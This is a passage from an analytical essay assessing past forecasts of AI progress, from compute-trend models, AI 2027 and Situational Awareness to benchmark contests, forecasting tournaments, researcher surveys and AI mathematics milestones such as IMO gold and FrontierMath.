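The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. Their spending forecasts run to 2050, and growth might well be slower over that longer period. Some of Epoch AI's evidence also appeared after the tournament ended in October 2022. But the participants' short-run forecasts were too low as well. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, released two months after that deadline, had cost about $400 million.

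The forecasters mostly gave reasons why growth would stop. Some pointed out that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a 44-fold improvement is hard to repeat. One team expected a shortage of text to keep models small and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4, released the following March, used over 30 times as much training compute as Chinchilla.

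The participants' estimates of the model's inputs explain only part of their scepticism. With the superforecasters' estimates, Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Most participants evidently disagreed with the theory that enough effective compute would transform the economy, rather than with the trends.

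### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *Situational Awareness*

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) imagines the future year by year instead of calculating a date. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they worked, and then to act as agents, alone and in organised groups. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. He also predicted that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would control what they said. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) lists all of these as the main technical successes and counts most of the political and cultural predictions as wrong.

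That list came from asking what companies would build once larger models were available. Extrapolating a benchmark trend would not have produced most of it. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities, so the essay has no Brier score, and picking the most memorable claims afterwards could make it look more accurate than it was. Still, chains of thought and teams of agents were unusual predictions in 2021.

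Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. He assumed that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, a year. Together they give tenfold growth in effective compute a year, very close to the Epoch AI figure that Alexander used against Cotra. Aschenbrenner based his target on the gaps between earlier models instead of on the brain. He argued that another jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could by 2027 produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

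Nathan Delisle audited the growth rates a year later and found that the evidence roughly supported them, with individual models falling within about a factor of three of the trend. Aschenbrenner also expected models to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. That looks right on benchmarks of professional tasks but is less clear in ordinary work, where Epoch AI found that even the best models did not meet its standard for an employee. The deadline for his forecast about AI researchers is the end of 2027.

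His clearest mistake was expecting open-weight models to fall far behind because leading companies would keep their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind. The error came from an assumption about how well companies could protect their methods and how quickly others could reproduce them, rather than from the compute trends.

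### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave feedback a much larger role. In its scenario, companies use AI to do AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. If AI doubles the speed of research, a year's progress takes six months, and the next year's worth takes even less time. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

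The part of the model that set the date for automated coding drew heavy criticism. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and infinitely many take only 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Starting from a much shorter horizon delays that date surprisingly little. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the data did not justify a curve of this shape. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the scenario's own forecasters did.

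Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later conceded much of this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether doublings would speed up. The three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, though that is also difficult to measure.

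In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what had happened. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averages over categories were 58–66%, but the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as agents that are impressive but unreliable, were on pace.

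The grade also depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The published curve is the one readers saw, so it seems fairer to count 0.66 against the forecast and to treat 1.04 as evidence about the model.

Compute was mostly on pace, but AI's contribution to research was behind the forecast. The original estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025 was too high, and later estimates for the end of that year were close to what had been assumed for the beginning. This error in an input was important because the feedback starts from it. The 2025 results barely tested the feedback itself, since AI was not yet speeding up research very much. Someone who had extended the four-month doubling time would have forecast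 time horizons about as well without modeling the feedback.

### The authors' changing dates

At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which pushed the end date to mid-2030. They then began to move their own forecasts earlier again.

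| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year; medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation in 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or the early 2030s (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

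These forecasts don't all concern the same event. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The November forecast put this harder milestone in the calendar year before Kokotajlo's April median for the easier one, so the forecast moved further than the dates suggest.

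In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based the change mainly on METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming that no one would deliberately slow development by much.

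A plain trend could not have supported a change this large, because a faster doubling time alone gives no reason to expect further acceleration. The feedback model does give one, but it makes the forecast very sensitive to an estimate from a single company. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, an 80% share for AI would mean a contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and a speed-up of 1.2 would be weak grounds for moving the date to 2027. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the July grading, in which overall progress was still behind the scenario. Either progress has sped up a great deal since then, or AI has begun to help with research at a lower level of ability than expected, or Anthropic is not typical.

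## Forecasting contests and surveys

Cotra, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo each chose which quantities to forecast and what would count as success. In a contest, everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, and the organiser scores them all by one rule. That meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, though some participants still know more than others.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

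In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, and forecasters entered probability distributions instead of single numbers.

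| Benchmark | Task | Record in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school contest mathematics | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | – | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | – | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

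The results for MATH and MMLU fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had, and he thought most of his colleagues expected less still. Someone had told his research group, which created MATH, that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

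Simple rules would have done no better than the forecasters. The record on MATH had stayed at about 7% since the benchmark came out in January 2021, so extrapolating the trend gave the same forecast as assuming no change. Both would have missed by 43 points, and the forecasters missed by 38. On MMLU, a no-change forecast would have missed by 24 points, and the forecasters missed by 11. With so little history for MATH, the best evidence was probably how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Such cases justified a much wider range for MATH, but hardly a central forecast of 50%.

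*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had examined a different trend, the rise in accuracy with model size. It reported that this rise was very slow and that, if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as bigger models. That was about right. Google's Minerva, which set the new record, was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among its answers. But the trend did not indicate when someone would try this.

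The size of the error also depended on when Google published Minerva's result, which was June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had waited until July 1, the record would still have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would instead have been too high by nearly 6 points.

The one-day accident does not explain the error in the longer-range forecasts. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that AI would beat 50.3% within four more years. Hypermind's miss on MMLU may be partly explained by its software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but Samotsvety's forecasters faced no such limit.

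### Adding up the sources of improvement

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. He looked at overall trends, then listed specific ways systems might improve and estimated how much each would add. For MATH, the list included bigger models, more training on mathematical text, better chains of thought and an improvement on majority voting. He thought bigger models alone might add 6 points.

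The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU record reached 86.4%, at the 66th. Neither result was unusual under his forecast. The table compares both results with what two simple rules would have predicted from the 2021 and 2022 records.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change since June 2022 | 50% | 68% |
| Same gain in log-odds as in the previous year | 93% | 85% |
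| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The trend rule would have been almost exactly right on MMLU but 24 points too high on MATH, where the previous year's gain came mostly from a single jump. Two data points are too few to establish a reliable trend. A careful forecaster would also have noticed that Minerva had already used several of the obvious improvements, which Steinhardt took into account in his list.

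His reasoning was less accurate than his percentiles. He forgot that bigger models would also train on more text. He also overlooked the possibility that the next record-holder would have less specialised training than Minerva. It was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Researchers did find a better method than a majority vote, worth about 10 points, but the contest's rules excluded it because of the data they had used. These mistakes partly cancelled out. On MMLU he correctly expected most of the gain to come from scaling up models, though he slightly underestimated how much.

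Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU again, even though their deadline was a month later than Steinhardt's. When he published his forecast, their median was 72.5%. He pointed out that taking the better of Minerva's and Chinchilla's existing results in each subject would already give 74.2%. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt, or slightly better in his view. Sarma and colleagues likewise rate Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated and Hypermind as the furthest off. That ranking is based on very little evidence, because GPT-4 or a version of it set both records, so anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was likely to miss both.

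### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the low spending and efficiency forecasts in the previous section, was much larger. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about those dangers and about nearer-term events that might show whose judgment to trust. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

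Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists began more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that after four months of discussion neither group had persuaded the other much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on three language benchmarks. (QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.)

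| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected lower scores than AI achieved. Experts gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times as much probability as superforecasters did, and their forecasts of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad were also less inaccurate.

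The superforecasters initially missed the news that Minerva had just scored 50% on MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024, then two years away, was 55%. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, but their final forecasts were still too low.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This may be partly because experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where it made their forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So the experts' better results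 on AI don't necessarily show that they understood it better. Experts may simply be more optimistic about the technologies they study, and optimism made forecasts more accurate on AI.

### Two simple rules against 169 people

The institute also scored two algorithms on the resolved questions, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The typical participant beat neither, although participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

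The score is limited evidence for extrapolation in AI because it pools AI with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change gets both kinds right and requires no skill at forecasting technology.

Forecasting no change worked badly on the AI benchmarks. By the tournament's final stage, the MATH record was about 50%, and the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, which proved too low. A no-change forecast made at that point would have missed by more than 30 points, compared with less than 20 for the experts. But forecasters also had little trend to extrapolate, because the MATH record had risen from 7% to 50% in a single jump.

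According to Planned Obsolescence, both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100–180 million. By 2025, training GPT-4.5 had already cost about $400 million by Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice the top of that range. Discussion made the experts less accurate on this question, because they started with considerably higher forecasts and lowered them after talking with the superforecasters, who raised theirs by less.

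The tournament was also meant to show whether people who forecast the next few years well have distinctive views about the long run, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, includes one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

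### Metaculus and the danger of pooling

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money and horizons from six months to over six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. An analyst pooled these questions and found the outcomes spread evenly over the forecast distributions, as they should be if forecasters were not biased in either direction.

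Metaculus forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing measures and the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the average. Forecasts of economic measures were also a little high, but chance could explain the difference.

The questions are only weak evidence that AI did well on tests while the resources behind it fell short of expectations. One of the computing measures was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases have none of the chips used to train AI. The biggest forecasting errors on computing came from jumps in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by the pandemic's supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Counts of new papers over six months depend partly on conference deadlines. These results are consistent with the fast growth in training compute for leading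 models over the same years.

Metaculus scored these questions on a logarithmic scale. A forecast scores zero if it gives the actual outcome the same probability as an even spread over the allowed range would, and each additional point doubles that probability. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, so they typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. Timing may explain some of the difference, because many AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved. Within the tournament, though, forecasts made two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

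An earlier critic had called Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI "near chance". Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 of its resolved AI questions and objected that the critic's own figure, a Brier score of 0.207, is clearly better than a coin flip's 0.25. That seems right, but a coin flip is a very weak baseline, and so is an even spread over a range that the question-writer chose. For questions about benchmarks, the trend in earlier scores would be a more useful baseline.

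### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024 forecasters had more data to extrapolate. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict results for the end of 2025 and got 421 entries. Most respondents who worked in AI had five years' experience or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results.

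| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was also almost exactly right on FrontierMath. The group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress, and its expectations for these benchmarks were about right.

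The largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two recurring mistakes. Many argued that the benchmark was hard without extending the trend in its scores, and it was unclear how they got from "hard" to a number. Others reasoned about companies' incentives rather than how good the models would be. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that excelled at hacking problems would attract scrutiny, but companies published the scores.

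The respondents' arguments led them to overestimate the score on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that its problems suited reasoning models, that companies trained their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores often rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thought all three arguments were sound and could not explain why the score had stopped at about 81%. Mistakes probably affected only 5–10% of the problems, and the many models in Epoch AI's own tests had together solved 87% of them.

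The two misses are closer in size when measured in log-odds. The respondents predicted a rise of about 1.1 on both benchmarks, but Cybench rose by 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified by 0.5. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about two on Cybench and too high by about the same factor on SWE-bench Verified. The Cybench miss looks much bigger in percentage points mainly because scores there were in the middle of the range, where the same change in log-odds produces a larger change in percentage points.

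People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beliefs about when AI will transform the world evidently add little to one-year benchmark forecasts when people already work from recent scores. They might matter more in ten-year forecasts.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mostly because of the weapons forecast. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. But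 the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with only basic training, which seems to be what happened. The argument about new threats may therefore have been correct even though it led to the wrong forecast.

Respondents did worse on quantities outside the laboratory. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

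### What AI researchers expected

Surveys reach many more AI researchers than contests do and cover events years or decades away. But a respondent may spend only a few minutes on a question, never revises the answer and has no prize to win. Steinhardt suspects that effort and incentives matter. In 2022 he thought researchers would underestimate benchmark progress even more than generalists, but the AI experts in the persuasion tournament did better than the generalists. He guessed that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's forecasters had to give careful numbers and were paid for accuracy.

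The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked researchers when AI would be able to do several dozen specific tasks. The median forecast was 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing high-school essays as well as people do. Planned Obsolescence judged the forecasts reasonably well calibrated as a set, but found that progress was slower than researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the same year as the survey, so games may have looked like the area where AI was advancing fastest.

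AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents thought it would take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer easily looked-up questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT or GPT-4 did both within months. The 2016 respondents' ten-year forecast for essays was about three years too late, a fairly small error. The 2022 respondents could already examine GPT-3, yet they failed to foresee a capability that was almost finished.

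The third survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was far larger. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond, because people who find AI alarming or exciting might be keener to answer. In aggregate, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help.

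By the end of 2026, coding agents could very probably do the first and third of these. That doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because someone who gives an event even odds by 2028 expects it to come earlier about half the time. Bias can only be shown across many milestones, and in 2022 and 2023 the surprises in language were repeatedly in the same direction.

Most press coverage concerned one date, the year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The median estimate was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, or about 2061. It was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys came just after ChatGPT drew wide attention to progress in language. Grace and colleagues also recruited from six conferences and journals in 2023 instead of the two they had used before, which might account for some of the change. But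 if ChatGPT caused most of the change, respondents were reacting to a famous product and had given too little weight to a trend that was visible earlier in benchmark scores.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, first seen in 2016, persisted and was larger than any change between surveys. In 2023 the even-odds date for every occupation was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. In 2022 it had been 2164, over a century after the date for tasks. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The definitions differ slightly, but not enough to justify a 69-year gap. Perhaps people picture a list of problems when they read "task" and a surgeon or a schoolteacher when they read "occupation". Neither date can be a settled belief that researchers formed by studying the technology, so it makes little sense to compare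 either one with a trend to within a few years.

The latest survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was around 2054, almost three decades later than it happened.

### Comparing the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and Todd thinks they were not far off. If a leader said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

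Much of the comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, Todd predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Panellists also typically expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated interval, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

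Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by then. Most of the underestimates were of test scores, task length and company revenue.

The ranking has limits. Progress sped up during the period, so whichever group habitually predicted the fastest progress was likely to come first. The same habit would have made forecasts less accurate in the years when researchers expected too much of robots and games. Company leaders also know about models that outsiders haven't seen and decide how much to spend on the next one, so they have information that other forecasters lack. They also rarely give probabilities. If a leader confidently promises something "in six months" and it takes 18, the forecast would score very badly under a scoring rule, even though it counts as fairly accurate under Todd's rule of thumb.

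The AI Digest results suggest that the period matters more than the type of forecaster. The respondents were mostly junior and self-selected, but their median forecast was close on most benchmarks because many of them started from the latest scores and expected the pace to continue. Cotra came third in that contest. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon, also mostly from the trend, and by March the forecast looked much too low. The method had worked well for 2025, but progress in 2026 was faster than the earlier trend.

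Company leaders might also have ranked below the superforecasters if Todd had scored forecasts of how long a task AI could finish in ordinary office work. For matched models in Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies, the horizons implied by benchmark scores at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

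## Mathematics from olympiad problems to open conjectures

Mathematics is a good field for comparing forecasts of AI because a grader or a computer can check solutions. Forecasters also recorded numerical forecasts for contest problems for school students, research-level problems with known answers, and problems that nobody had solved. AI succeeded at all three sooner than most forecasters expected.

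### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who get six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts had given it 8.6%.

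Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI progress to be mostly continuous, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. They argued about this in November 2021, and in February 2022 Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out a disagreement that events could settle, over whether an AI built before the IMO could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

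Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
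| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought gold unlikely, and all four forecasts scored much worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip.

Christiano did better on a second forecast. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He specified in advance that this would be problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and both gold-standard systems failed to solve it.

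Christiano trusted trends, but he did not use one to reach his 8% for gold, which was lower than Yudkowsky's 16%. He wrote at the time that the bet hardly tested extrapolation, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate". Instead, he looked up past problems and medal thresholds and judged what a machine could do with them. Yudkowsky gave his figure before looking into the details. Both figures were mechanism-informed judgments, so the outcome counts against Christiano's sense of what machines find hard, not against trend extrapolation.

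His belief in continuity may still have lowered the number, since four years is a short time for gradual progress to go from almost nothing to gold. He said beforehand that losing would raise his estimate of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to 50%. There was an intermediate step in 2024, when DeepMind's system came within a point of gold, although it took up to three days on some problems. After that result, forecasters had good reason to go well above 16%.

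A commenter on Christiano's post argued that existing algebra software could probably solve most olympiad geometry, so a program might win gold in a year with convenient problems. The commenter had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest. The argument was a good reason to raise the probability of a gold medal, but the systems of 2025 were instead general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

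### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The first three scores below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the last comes from Todd.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
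| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| December 2024, with o3 | 24% | −1.2 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, but longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then, but AI passed 90% more than four years before that date.

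The panel's starting score was 19%, lower than o3's 24%, presumably because it came from a different test set-up. The experts forecast a rise from 19% to 75% in about five and a half years, which is less than 0.5 in log-odds a year. The actual score rose by about 0.8 in 2025 and then by 3.1 in the next nine months, so the forecast was too slow even for 2025.

The play-money prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* did better. In July 2025 it gave a 41% chance that AI would first reach 80% in 2026 and a 57% chance that it would do so by the end of 2026.

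Extrapolation at the end of 2025 could have produced very different forecasts for September 2026, depending on the starting point. A line from o3's 24% through the year-end score gives 55%. A line from the 2% before o3, which includes the jump to 24%, gives 91%, close to the result. On the older MATH benchmark, including a sudden jump had produced a forecast more than 20 points too high. The two cases support opposite conclusions about whether to count a jump as part of the trend.

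The benchmark also changed on June 12, 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The scores for 2025 and September 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test.

The errors may have hidden some of the earlier progress. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a dated list of its findings, includes an October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Only about 58% of the original problems turned out to be free of errors, so part of the apparent limit on the models may have been a limit of the answer key. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the score at the end of 2025 was really about 70% of the sound ones. Progress in 2026 would still have been about twice as fast as in 2025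 on that basis. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason for some caution about its models' scores.)

### Set problems and new ideas

High benchmark scores didn't persuade most forecasters that AI would soon do original mathematics. Their main argument was that whoever writes a test problem already knows a solution, which is usually close to familiar methods. People who know those methods well have failed to solve the famous open problems, so these presumably need ideas that aren't in any textbook. Practice on problems with known answers may not teach a model to come up with such ideas.

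Todd relied partly on this argument in giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing "genuinely novel insights". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Todd also failed to foresee how quickly AI would master FrontierMath, so the argument was not the only source of the error.

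The superforecaster Dan Mayland said he did not know whether benchmarks were a useful guide, because the prize problems require deep thought over very long periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he estimated that the seven problems, one of which has been solved, had been around for 100 years on average. He gave more weight to an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one.

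| Forecaster | When AI would solve, or help to solve, a problem of this standing |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median around 2054 |
| Murphy and colleagues' experts, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 |

The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Its criteria were stricter, requiring that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming breakthroughs. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

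### From First Proof to the Riemann hypothesis

By January 2026 AI had solved a few open problems, most of them minor. That month, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt was asked about the hardest problems AI could solve, and he said olympiad gold was a good baseline. When Epoch AI's researchers announced *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, they thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved.

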